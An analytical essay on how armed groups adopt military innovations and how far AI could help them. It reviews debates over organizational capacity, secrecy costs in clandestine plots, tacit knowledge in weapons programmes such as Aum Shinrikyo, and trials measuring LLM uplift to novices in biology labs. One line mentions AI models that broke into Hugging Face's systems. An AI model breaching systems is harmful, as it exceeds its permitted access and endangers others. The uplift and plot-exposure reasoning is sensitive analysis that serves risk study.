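Gilli and Gilli reworked this test in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that it does not support the theory. Their criticism was about this case, and their own forecast that advanced drones would spread slowly draws on Horowitz. After Horowitz replied, they restated their objections and answered his in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015).

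The most damaging objection is that Horowitz calculated every group's age as of 2006, whether or not the group still existed by then. A group that formed in 1983 and collapsed a year later has an age of 23, while one that formed in 2005 and lasted just as long has an age of 1. The variable therefore measures how long ago a group formed rather than how long it had to grow rigid.

This changes the meaning of the steep curve for religious groups. A group in its "first five years" is one that started in 2001 or later, and a group at year fifteen is one that started in 1991. Of the 41 adopters, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They may have adopted suicide bombing because young organizations are flexible, but their founders may equally have set out to fight the United States and its allies with the tactic al-Qaeda had just made famous. The data can't separate these explanations.

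Groups from different periods also had different chances to learn from others' suicide attacks. A group active from 1977 to 1987 saw very few, whereas one active over the following decade could watch the campaigns of the Tamil Tigers and Hamas. Roughly two-thirds of the adoptions that Horowitz lists date from 2002 or later, when every group must have known about the tactic.

Gilli and Gilli also reject Horowitz's assumption that all groups under constant threat of destruction have reason to consider an effective new tactic. If some groups never wanted to use suicide attacks, his test wrongly counts them as unable to adopt them. Many violent groups seem not to have wanted to. Kalyvas and Sánchez-Cuenca, in *Killing without Dying* (2005), point out that the Basque group ETA, Italy's Red Brigades and Peru's Shining Path never used suicide missions, and that Algeria's Armed Islamic Group, which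 massacred civilians dozens of times, used only one. The Algerian case is hard to explain with a theory about capacity, because a group that has organized one such attack could presumably organize a second. Kalyvas and Sánchez-Cuenca explain much of this restraint by a group's dependence on local people who might turn against it. Horowitz objects that the Tamil Tigers depended on their public about as much as the Provisional IRA did, and carried out 191 suicide attacks by 2003.

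A group facing a heavily protected enemy has more reason to use attackers who don't need to escape. To account for this motive, Gilli and Gilli added a measure of how mechanized the enemy's army was, based on the number of tanks and other armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers. With this control, the theory's key variable no longer had a statistically significant effect at the usual 5 percent level in seven of their nine models. Groups fighting more mechanized armies were more likely to adopt such attacks.

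### Horowitz's answer, and what survives

In the reply that Gilli and Gilli quote, Horowitz says that what matters is whether a group began before or after the tactic first appeared in the early 1980s, because a group that already had its routines by then should find the change harder. He ran new tests that controlled for each group's last active year and left out groups that had disappeared before 1987.

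He also criticized the mechanization measure. Suicide bombers mostly strike fixed targets such as police stations, or buses in the case of Hamas, and the number of tanks in a country is a poor measure of how well it guards either. The mechanization data also end in 2001, before most of the adoptions. Gilli and Gilli reply that about 77 percent of suicide attacks hit security or political targets, which states usually protect, and that a crude measure should hide a real relationship more often than it creates a false one. They deliberately used the older data because suicide attacks after 2001 may have caused countries to spend more on their armies.

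By their account, Horowitz had no answer on motive. He also concedes a good deal in defending the age measure, because a claim about groups that started before or after 1981 is partly about the times they lived in. The test is therefore weak evidence that groups become too rigid to change as they age.

A later study gives both sides some support. Goldenberg (2023), in *Industrialized Martyrdom*, followed 140 groups year by year from 1998 to 2012 and found that older groups, and groups that took up suicide attacks late in their existence, carried out fewer of them, while groups facing more soldiers carried out more. But he measured how heavily groups used the tactic, and a group can adopt a tactic and rarely use it.

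Will and capacity may not be completely separable. *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* (Braun and Genkin, 2014) reports that groups from more collectivist cultures were more likely to adopt suicide bombing, because attackers were easier to recruit and self-sacrifice provoked less backlash. Such a culture makes a group both more able and more inclined to use suicide attacks.

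The distinction between paying for an innovation and reorganizing around it is still useful, and Gilli and Gilli say they believe organization affects the spread of military innovations in general. The al-Qaeda episode is still relevant too, because the group had the will and the money but still had to send people to learn. The finding about links between groups also still stands, and Chávez and Swed later found such links to be the best predictor for drones. The objection about motive applies equally to AI. An armed group that makes no visible use of it may be unable to, or may be content with what it has.

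### How much reorganization AI demands

AI's place in Horowitz's scheme depends on how a group uses it. A group that uses a chatbot to translate a statement pays almost nothing and changes only how it does that one task. Such uses should spread to almost every group that wants them. Letting software choose targets or assign people to jobs is a much bigger change, because commanders have to give up those decisions.

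The US armed forces show how far apart these two levels can be, even for an organization with more money than any armed group and early access to the best models. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports an intelligence official's account of the Pentagon's Maven targeting system. Staff could previously process fewer than a hundred targets a day. Image-recognition software raised this to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's model Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces then struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. Steckler, a former army aviation officer, thinks this made airstrikes faster and more numerous without changing how the United States fights or bringing it strategic success.

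He describes eight barriers to deeper change, using autonomous drones as his main example. He writes only about US forces, so the comparison with small groups here is an inference.

| Barrier | Example from the US armed forces | In a small armed group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry the computing power that good autonomy needs | The same, with fewer engineers to work on it |
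| Cultural inertia | Army aviation treated drones as accessories to helicopters | Weaker in a new group, but old ones have habits too |
| Bureaucratic processes | A programme to field thousands of drones within two years delivered hundreds | Mostly absent |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an outdated drone | No legislature, though perhaps a sponsor or a local public |
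| Industrial challenges | Avoiding Chinese parts makes drones far more expensive | Free to buy Chinese parts, but unable to manufacture at scale |
| Testing and evaluation | An unmanned helicopter ordered in 2012 got clearance for operations in 2019 | Little formal testing, and more accidents |
| Integration | Crews need training, and units must share airspace and radio frequencies | Smaller in scale, but somebody still has to train and do repairs |
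| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire | No legal review, though leaders still want control over targets |

A small group is almost entirely free of procurement rules, legislatures, formal testing and legal review. Steckler expects that a total war would remove most of these constraints for the United States too. Ukraine has cut the time it takes to test and approve unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and a Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that when a new system fails, "we simply stop using it." Armed groups already live in something like a permanent war.

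The cultural barrier is closest to Horowitz's theory, and Steckler illustrates it with an example from his own career. In Iraq in 2006, a US aviation brigade paired drones with Apache helicopters, and its commander says the share of successful missions rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. The army then spent about a decade attaching an ageing drone, the Shadow, to Apache units. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in weather that the helicopters could, and some units left theirs behind when they deployed. The programme still ran until 2025, because officers won promotion by reporting success and had no good way to report anything else.

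The leader of a thirty-person group would probably notice within weeks that a tool was useless. But even a young group in urgent need may still reject a useful one. Senior commanders in Ukraine at first resisted cheap drones steered through a video feed because the drones looked primitive, even though the country's survival was at stake.

A small group still has to solve technical problems, fit AI into the way it works, and trust it enough to use it. During the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship delayed installing an AI-based software update because he was unsure about relying on it in combat. A cell that has spent a year preparing a single attack has even less reason to hand part of it to a system it has never used under pressure.

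### The secrecy problem

Unlike armies, which can reorganize in the open, most terrorist groups have to hide from the state while they do it. *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (Shapiro, 2013) argues that secrecy conflicts with running an organization at all.

Leaders of armed and criminal groups have to delegate, and the people they rely on don't want exactly what they want. Some waste money or pocket it, and others carry out attacks that hurt the cause. An ordinary employer deals with this through supervisors, receipts and reports. A secret group can use these too, but each supervisor is another person who knows about its activities, and the police can seize receipts and intercept reports. Tighter control over money and the choice of targets therefore tends to make the group less secure.

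In a review of the book, Marone (2014) lists four factors that ease or worsen the conflict: how far members' wishes differ from leaders', how selective the violence has to be, how unsure members are about which attacks help, and how much pressure the state puts on the group.

Shapiro read 108 memoirs by members of 40 groups, going back to 1880, and found paperwork and bureaucracy in many of them. Al-Qaeda's records included audits and employment contracts that specified holidays. Al-Qaeda in Iraq kept memos, organization charts and personnel forms, and became more bureaucratic over time. We know this because US-led forces captured a batch of its files near Sinjar in 2007, which illustrates the risk of keeping such records.

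A plot's risk of exposure grows with the number of people involved and the time they take. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that each member has a 1 percent chance every month of exposing the plot, through an arrest, a careless message or a change of heart. Twenty people working for a year run that risk 240 times, so their chance of keeping the plot secret is about 9 percent (0.99^240). Five people working for a year run it 60 times, and their chance is about 55 percent. Twenty people working for only three months also run it 60 times, so they have the same chance as the five.

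The calculation assumes that each member's risk is independent of the others' and constant from month to month, which isn't quite true of real groups. If most of the danger comes from something the members share, such as a courier or a phone network, members are exposed together, and the plot has a better chance than 9 percent. But the average risk may rise as a group grows, because the first five members are often old friends and the twentieth usually isn't. An attack or an arrest nearby can also raise everyone's risk at once.

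Groups also differ in how careful they are. Suppose half of all twenty-person plots run a monthly risk of 0.2 percent per member and the other half 1.8 percent. The average risk is still 1 percent, but about 32 percent of the plots now survive the year instead of 9 percent, and almost all of the survivors belong to the careful half. The large plots that the police miss are therefore likely to be the work of unusually disciplined people, which is one reason the 9 percent figure is not very reassuring.

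According to Social Science Space's *Book Review* (2015), Shapiro called the organization behind the September 11 attacks the exception that proves the rule, because no group could any longer be as secure as al-Qaeda was in Afghanistan before 2001, or attack on the same scale. His conclusion depends on groups not having a refuge. Islamic State soon had one in the cities it governed, and Hamas prepared the attack of 7 October 2023 from territory it ran. A group that controls territory can keep an office, though it still has to worry about spies and airstrikes.

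The Provisional IRA partly escaped this tradeoff without holding territory. Between 1976 and 1979 it moved to a structure of small cells, set up an internal security squad, trained members to resist interrogation, and created a separate command for the north. It became more secure and more efficient without losing much control. Marone notes that Shapiro admits this seems to contradict his own theory. Shapiro explains that the group had acquired "new organizational technology" and that such innovations are rare among terrorists. Marone asks what that phrase covers and whether such innovations are really so rare. AI makes these questions more pressing because it could do some of the work that a secret group would otherwise need more members to do.

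### AI in place of members

AI can take over much of a group's desk work, including translating, drafting propaganda and letters, summarizing documents, keeping accounts, writing software, and comparing plans. A group that once needed an English speaker and a programmer may now need neither, so two fewer people could reveal its secrets.

How much of this work a group can hand to an AI agent, a model that carries out a series of steps by itself, depends partly on how long the agent can work before somebody has to step in. Agents can work on software for a long time, as the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems did. Steckler reports that researchers expect accuracy and consistency to remain a problem for agents in high-stakes uses. That forecast may prove wrong for code, which an agent can run and correct until it works. It is more convincing for a plan that depends on guards, traffic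 and nervous accomplices, because nobody finds out whether the plan is right until the group carries it out.

Other work is much harder to hand over to AI. Software can't drive a van or hide someone in a spare room. It can find possible recruits online and talk to them for weeks, but it can't reliably tell which of them would keep quiet under arrest or which are police officers. Groups have usually judged whom to trust through family, friendship and shared danger. Horowitz describes the recruitment of suicide attackers as a social process in which the organization keeps reinforcing a decision that the recruit might otherwise reverse. A chatbot might supply some of that encouragement, but it is less clear that it could do so for a group whose members also have to trust one another.

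AI could make it easier for a leader to enforce discipline, for example by checking expense claims or spotting a cell that is drifting from its orders. But members would first have to write down their expenses and movements, so the group would have more records that could be lost or seized. Unlike a human accountant, the software does not embezzle or defect, but the group would have to put its accounts on a computer to use it.

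AI may also only modestly reduce the number of people needed for a large operation, because most of them do physical work. Pilots made up only about a third of the estimated team behind the drone attack on Gao airport, and better software would reduce the number of pilots needed before it replaced the people who moved and repaired the drones.

In the invented example, removing two people from a twenty-person plot raises its chance of staying secret for a year from 9 to 11 percent. Removing two from a five-person plot raises it from 55 to 70 percent. The proportional gain is the same, but the small plot started with a better chance, so it gains 15 percentage points instead of 2. AI could help the larger group more by saving time than by reducing its numbers, if planning and research take up most of the year. If the group is waiting for money, materials or a recruit with the right job, faster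 planning changes little.

Using AI also creates a new way to be caught, because a company that runs a chatbot can keep records of conversations and give them to the police. Suppose AI lets the twenty-person plot manage with fifteen, which raises its chance of staying secret from 9 to 16 percent. If using a hosted chatbot adds just a quarter of a percentage point to each remaining member's monthly risk of exposing the plot, that chance falls back to about 10 percent, which removes most of the benefit.

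A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computer sends no conversations to a provider. The computer can still be captured, as the files at Sinjar were, and investigators might learn more from a long history of questions and drafts than from a personnel form. The group also needs someone who can run the model, which is usually weaker than the ones providers host.

The secrecy problem nearly disappears for a person acting alone, who in the same example would go undetected for a year 89 percent of the time. But lone attackers have nobody to divide the work with. AI gives them some help with the desk work, so it may make more difference to them than to any organized group. Because a lone attacker has no accomplices who could inform on him, the log of his conversations with the AI may be the only evidence of the plan outside his home.

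## Skill: what can be learned from instructions and what needs practice

A group that stays small to keep its secrets has fewer skilled members, and education doesn't reliably provide the skills it lacks. In 2007 several well-educated men, including a medical doctor, tried and failed to set off car bombs in London and at Glasgow Airport. In 2005 four men had killed 52 people and themselves in bombings on London's trains and a bus. Kenney, in *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy*, calls the 2005 attackers petty criminals, yet they had the bomb-making skills that the doctor's group lacked. Two of the four had been to Pakistan, where they probably received some training.

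Written knowledge is what a manual can hold, such as quantities, sequences and common mistakes. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by practice or from a teacher and find hard to write down. Kenney's *Beyond the Internet* (2010) uses the Greek words *techne* for abstract technical knowledge and *mētis* for practical knowledge. During five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, Kenney found that militants took technical knowledge from manuals but learned to make bombs and handle weapons from experienced instructors at camps. He disagreed with the view, common at the time, that militants could train themselves online and no longer needed camps.

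He doesn't think the successful attackers were very skilled either. In an interview with NIJ, the research arm of the US Justice Department, he described the London attacks and the 2004 Madrid train bombings as full of basic mistakes and "sheer sloppiness". The Madrid bombs still killed more than 190 people, so attacking a crowded place with a simple weapon takes only modest skill. But the failures of 2007 suggest that some people who are good at studying never reach even that level.

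### Laboratories that had the instructions

More complicated weapons take far more skill, and even states have struggled to pass it on. Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how a Soviet institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent it to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, for production. The plant's staff had extensive protocols and samples but still couldn't make it. Reaching production took five years. Scientists from the institute had to come and work beside the local staff, and fitting the process to the plant's equipment, people and surroundings took another three years of experiments. The resulting weapon differed from the original design.

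She argues that tacit knowledge is held by individuals, teams and organizations. Individuals have habits that make an experiment work, some of which they don't know they have. A team that has worked together for years knows things that none of its members knows alone, and this knowledge tends to disappear when the team breaks up. The way an organization works can also help or hinder learning. A group that recruits one scientist gets only what that person can do. Covert programmes usually start with little expertise and organize themselves to avoid detection, which makes learning harder.

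The Soviet plant was trying to make a military weapon on an industrial scale, which no terrorist group needs to do, so its troubles are better evidence about large programmes than about a few people who would settle for a crude result.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo had almost all the resources a terrorist organization could want for such work. US Senate investigators estimated in 1995 that its assets exceeded a billion dollars. It had land, buildings, many thousands of followers, and recruits from good university science departments. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, turned to weapons of mass killing in 1990, after voters had rejected all its candidates for parliament. The Japanese police were cautious about investigating religious organizations, so the group worked for about five years with little interference.

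The most thorough account of what went wrong is *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011), for which Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the group. The biological programme failed completely. Its head, Seiichi Endo, had studied viruses as a graduate researcher at Kyoto University, but the programme worked mostly with bacteria. The group released material in and around Tokyo several times, including a 1993 attempt that led mainly to neighbours complaining about the smell, but as far as anyone knows the releases killed nobody.

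The chemical programme partly worked. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, made a nerve agent in the laboratory within about a year. An early attempt to kill the leader of a rival religious movement poisoned one of the attackers instead. In June 1994 the group killed eight people in Matsumoto, and in March 1995 it killed at least 13 on the Tokyo subway and sent thousands to hospital. It had also built a factory to make the agent in enormous quantities, but the factory leaked, broke down and never went into full production.

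In January 1995 a newspaper reported suspicious chemical traces near the group's compound, and the group destroyed most of its stock. It made the batch for the subway attack in a hurry shortly beforehand. The batch was impure and the method of release was crude, which probably saved many lives.

Danzig and colleagues concluded that chemical weapons are probably easier for terrorist groups to develop than biological ones, and that spreading either kind effectively is hard. They also blamed Aum's failures on its strict hierarchy, which got the programmes started and funded but distorted how members developed the weapons and judged their results. They warned against taking comfort from the failures, because failures had also preceded and accompanied the group's successes.

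Tacit knowledge explains part of this record. Tsuchiya's training suited his task better than Endo's suited his, and success in the laboratory didn't carry over to a factory. But bad management and fear of the police also explain much of it, and we can't determine from a single group how much each factor mattered. Endo's team might have learned early on from an AI tutor that its material was harmless, if anyone there had been willing to accept that.

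### What a tutor adds to a manual

A chatbot can help someone learning to weld in ways a book can't. It can explain a sentence he doesn't understand and answer follow-up questions. If he photographs a bad joint, it can list likely causes, including ones the book's author never thought of. It can also tailor its advice to his machine and metal. The scientists who travelled to Stepnogorsk were there largely to give this kind of help.

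A chatbot can't weld or supply the metal. People learn to weld by making many mistakes, and a chatbot can't make those mistakes safe. Armed groups find it especially hard to practise safely, because their mistakes can kill the learner, as the IRA's early mortars did, or attract the police.

Automated laboratories can replace some hands-on skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and run the instruments. People still had to build and configure it, prepare the chemicals, restock it and deal with several equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, with no living cells or animals. Using such a laboratory takes less skill than doing the experiments by hand, but an armed group would have to get access to one or build its own, and building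 one takes more expertise than the group was missing in the first place.

Ouagrham-Gormley also objects to the idea of an AI tutor because a beginner can't tell good advice from bad, so he may spend weeks following a mistake that the AI stated confidently. She adds that instructions remain written knowledge, however often the AI repeats them.

### What models and novices score on paper

Models began outscoring most human specialists on written tests some time ago. OpenAI's o3, released in early 2025, did better than 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its questions to people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who averaged 48 percent in chemistry and 38 percent in biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in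 December 2025, rated the best models up to 60 percent above the expert baseline and up to 90 percent better than experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments.

Novices do much better on the same kind of test when they use such models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) is the source of the fourfold gain in accuracy that Zhang describes. Its participants used models from around mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The fourfold figure is an odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Average accuracy rose from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent, which is closer to three and a half times. On a set of hard virology questions, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277 out of 1. The models often did better alone than the novices did when using them, so even on a written test the novices weren't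 getting all the help the models could give.

### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on hands-on work is still the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS cites, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The participants were recruited around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They got safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocol and no help from staff. They had to choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

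Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other group of 77 had the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was added in August. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

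There were five tasks, beginning with measuring small volumes of liquid accurately. The main outcome was completing the three central tasks, keeping cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

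The interval is so wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, they calculate that a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result therefore does not show that AI made no difference.

Other measurements point to a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8 percent of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3 percent of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider (79.7 against 62.5 percent) and statistically significant. People with AI also finished this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. Using a statistical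 model chosen after seeing the data, they also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The participants had much that a real group would lack, including a stocked laboratory and unlimited, legal attempts. But they worked alone for four hours a day, and the rules barred them from studying at home or asking anyone for help, both of which a determined team would do.

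### Which models the studies used

All of this evidence comes from models that are now well over a year old. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, lists earlier human trials. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild gain. Anthropic ran a laboratory study with eight people and found no benefit, while the results of a pilot with ten people tended to favour AI, but the pilot was too small to show much. Anthropic's later trials with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 found clear gains, but they measured the quality of written plans.

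Trials of 2026 models have also mostly assessed written plans. Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates either Claude Mythos Preview or the internet alone. Those with the model scored much higher, though none of their plans was fully workable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's own model or Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. However, the sample was tiny and included one extreme result, and the trial compared the two models with each other rather than with the internet.

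| Trial | Participants and task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students, written work | GPT-4 | At most a mild gain, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Written plans | Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2.53 and 1.70 times the score without AI |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices, written and computer tasks | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | Accuracy up from about 5 to over 17 percent |
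| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, laboratory work | Best models of mid-2025 | 5.2 percent finished with AI, 6.6 percent without |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 biologists with doctorates, written plans | Claude Mythos Preview | Average score of 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without |
| Reflection | A few novices, written plans | Beam, Kimi K3 | Inconclusive |

No one seems to have published a repeat of the large laboratory trial with 2026 models. The closest to a contrary result is a brief statement from AISI, quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, that in its internal studies "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. Without a comparison group, this is weak evidence of uplift, because more than half of the internet-only novices in Boston also managed the cell task.

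Developers are taking precautions before better trials are available. According to MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, the company already treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds. This classification determines how strictly Anthropic guards a model, but it doesn't mean that anyone has observed novices succeeding.

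### Why good answers did not become good work

Part of the gap arises in the interaction between the model and its user. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a similar gap in medicine. Models on their own identified the relevant condition in 94.9 percent of test cases, but members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than the control group. A written test supplies the relevant facts in technical language, whereas a novice has to notice which facts matter and ask about them. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph, although the ability to read photographs is one of the clearest advantages a model has over a manual.

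People also learn some things better by watching. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the group without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks and found a problem other than a lack of manual skill, although these facts fit the usual explanation that the novices knew what to do but couldn't physically do it. The DNA task began with a choice of materials that anyone could have made correctly at a desk. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people with AI who ordered materials had chosen the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, so poor laboratory work looked like the reason for most of the failures.

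But many of the 56 had ordered several sets of materials and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 33 people used the right materials in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used the right method. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41 percent, about double the 21 percent implied by the original count. The rate for an average novice may be lower, because the people who chose correctly were perhaps more able. Still, much of the failure came from bad advice. Finishing this task was also the only one of the 22 steps on which the internet group did better.

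The cell task supports the same conclusion. The researchers had expected it to be hard because it depends on clean technique and a practised eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the novices managed it using only the internet. Novices therefore did surprisingly well at a task thought to require a lot of tacit knowledge, and often failed at something that was partly a reasoning problem, even though people often cite this trial as proof of the tacit knowledge barrier.

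Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and handle badly written questions much better. Better advice should therefore help more novices complete the DNA task, though it is unclear how many would then fail at the next stage.

### A lasting barrier, or knowledge nobody wrote down

In a long-running debate, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that experts can't put some of their skill into words, so no text contains that part and a model trained on text can't pass it on. Observers have predicted since the 1980s that each new technology would let amateurs make biological weapons, and she notes that the same obstacles remained each time.

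Her critics reply that much of what people call tacit is merely unwritten. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, point to the Norwegian extremist who carried out difficult chemistry without a teacher to make the bomb that killed eight people in Oslo in 2011. He is a counterexample to the view that attackers need a camp, though his weeks of undisturbed work on a rented farm were a kind of practice. Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024 about a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon. That goes further than their evidence, because no novice tried to follow the guidance. When novices tried a related procedure in 2025 with better models, nearly all of them failed.

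In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) divide laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Running a whole procedure, or recognizing a common failure, takes weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that the last two skills are real barriers, but argue that the simplest routes to harm require neither.

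This breakdown makes AI look more useful than the phrase "tacit knowledge" suggests. Models score best on judgment, which is most of what people take years to learn. Most of what models can't do is handwork, which people learn in weeks. A novice with a good tutor might therefore need to learn only the handwork. But the scientists at Stepnogorsk had to see the plant for themselves, and the argument fails if the hardest judgments depend on things a novice wouldn't think to mention, such as a smell, or a habit the original team never noticed it had.

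Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, make a similar case about states that want nuclear weapons. They argue that models trained on open scientific literature and technical manuals may be able to guide less experienced staff through the steps of building a weapon. Companies have no commercial reason to build an AI for bomb design, but training a model to be good at physics, mathematics and coding gives it some of the relevant ability anyway. They cite Montgomery, who expects states to struggle to fit new technologies into nuclear programmes, as complexity and weak institutions slowed them in the past. They reply that AI is already so common that states will have people who can use it, much as Ukraine's drone racers became the core of its military drone force.

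The comparison is a good one, but the racers had spent years flying, so it hardly shows that software can replace practice. Allison and Herzog also simulate a race between hiding a nuclear programme and detecting one. The chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years is 16 percent with slow AI progress and 33 percent with very fast progress. It rises to 76 percent if states also become bolder as hiding gets easier. Allison and Herzog assume AI's effect on proliferators' abilities, so their results don't show whether AI transfers tacit knowledge. They do identify a limit on what AI can add, because even perfect advice doesn't supply the nuclear material a programme needs.

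The evidence on basic laboratory work now somewhat favours the critics, mainly because of the cell task and the reanalysis of the DNA task. The best available evidence on scaling up, or on getting a whole programme to work together, still comes from Aum and the Soviet plants, and it supports Ouagrham-Gormley's view.

### What would settle it

Repeating the Boston trial with current models would help a great deal, provided the new trial recorded why people failed. If novices got correct advice, followed it as well as they could and still failed about as often as before, the barrier would be a lack of practice, and better models wouldn't remove it. If their success rate rose with the accuracy of the advice, much of the knowledge they had lacked must have been the kind that can be put into words. A third group with a human mentor would show how much teaching could improve their success rate.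 If, to use invented figures, 6 percent finished with the internet, 25 percent with AI and 30 percent with a mentor, AI would have provided most of the improvement that a mentor can.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, recommends measuring information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately, which would make such a diagnosis possible. The Boston trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. In METR's account, one of the trial's senior authors argues for running a new trial about every six months and points out that adding another model is cheap once the participants are there. Reflection is in the early stages of its own laboratory trials.

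Even a large increase in novices' success wouldn't increase attacks by the same proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a repeat of the study found that AI multiplied novices' success by five. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

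Nobody seems to have published a controlled laboratory trial of experts or teams working with AI. METR expects such studies to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. They would also be closer to Aum's situation, since Aum had trained scientists who could read the literature and work at a bench, but got stuck trying to turn their results into a working factory.

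## Money, materials and suppliers

Aum had more than a billion dollars, so it could afford a factory that leaked and broke down. Most armed groups have far less, and they have to buy physical goods for their attacks and house, feed and pay their members between attacks. AI has become cheap enough that almost anyone can afford it, but these other costs have not fallen in the same way.

A single attack can be cheap. The British government's official account put the cost of the 2005 London bombings at less than £8,000, including the bombers' trips abroad. The September 11 attacks cost al-Qaeda between $400,000 and $500,000, according to the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry. The Commission also reported a CIA estimate that al-Qaeda was spending about $30 million a year, so its largest attack cost less than 2 percent of a year's spending.

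A large group spends most of its money on upkeep. Aymenn Jawad al-Tamimi, a researcher who collects Islamic State's internal documents, published a one-month budget from the winter of 2014–15 for the group's province around Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. The province spent about $5.6 million that month, 44 percent of it on fighters' pay and about 20 percent on military bases. Less than 3 percent went to media work, which AI could take over most easily, so even free AI would have saved the province very little.

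### What AI costs

The price of a given level of ability matters more to a lagging actor than the price of the newest model. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that this price has fallen about 13-fold a year. It compares the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, a newer OpenAI model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

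The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest just after that level is first reached, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls less than fivefold a year. A group that gets a capability late therefore avoids the highest prices.

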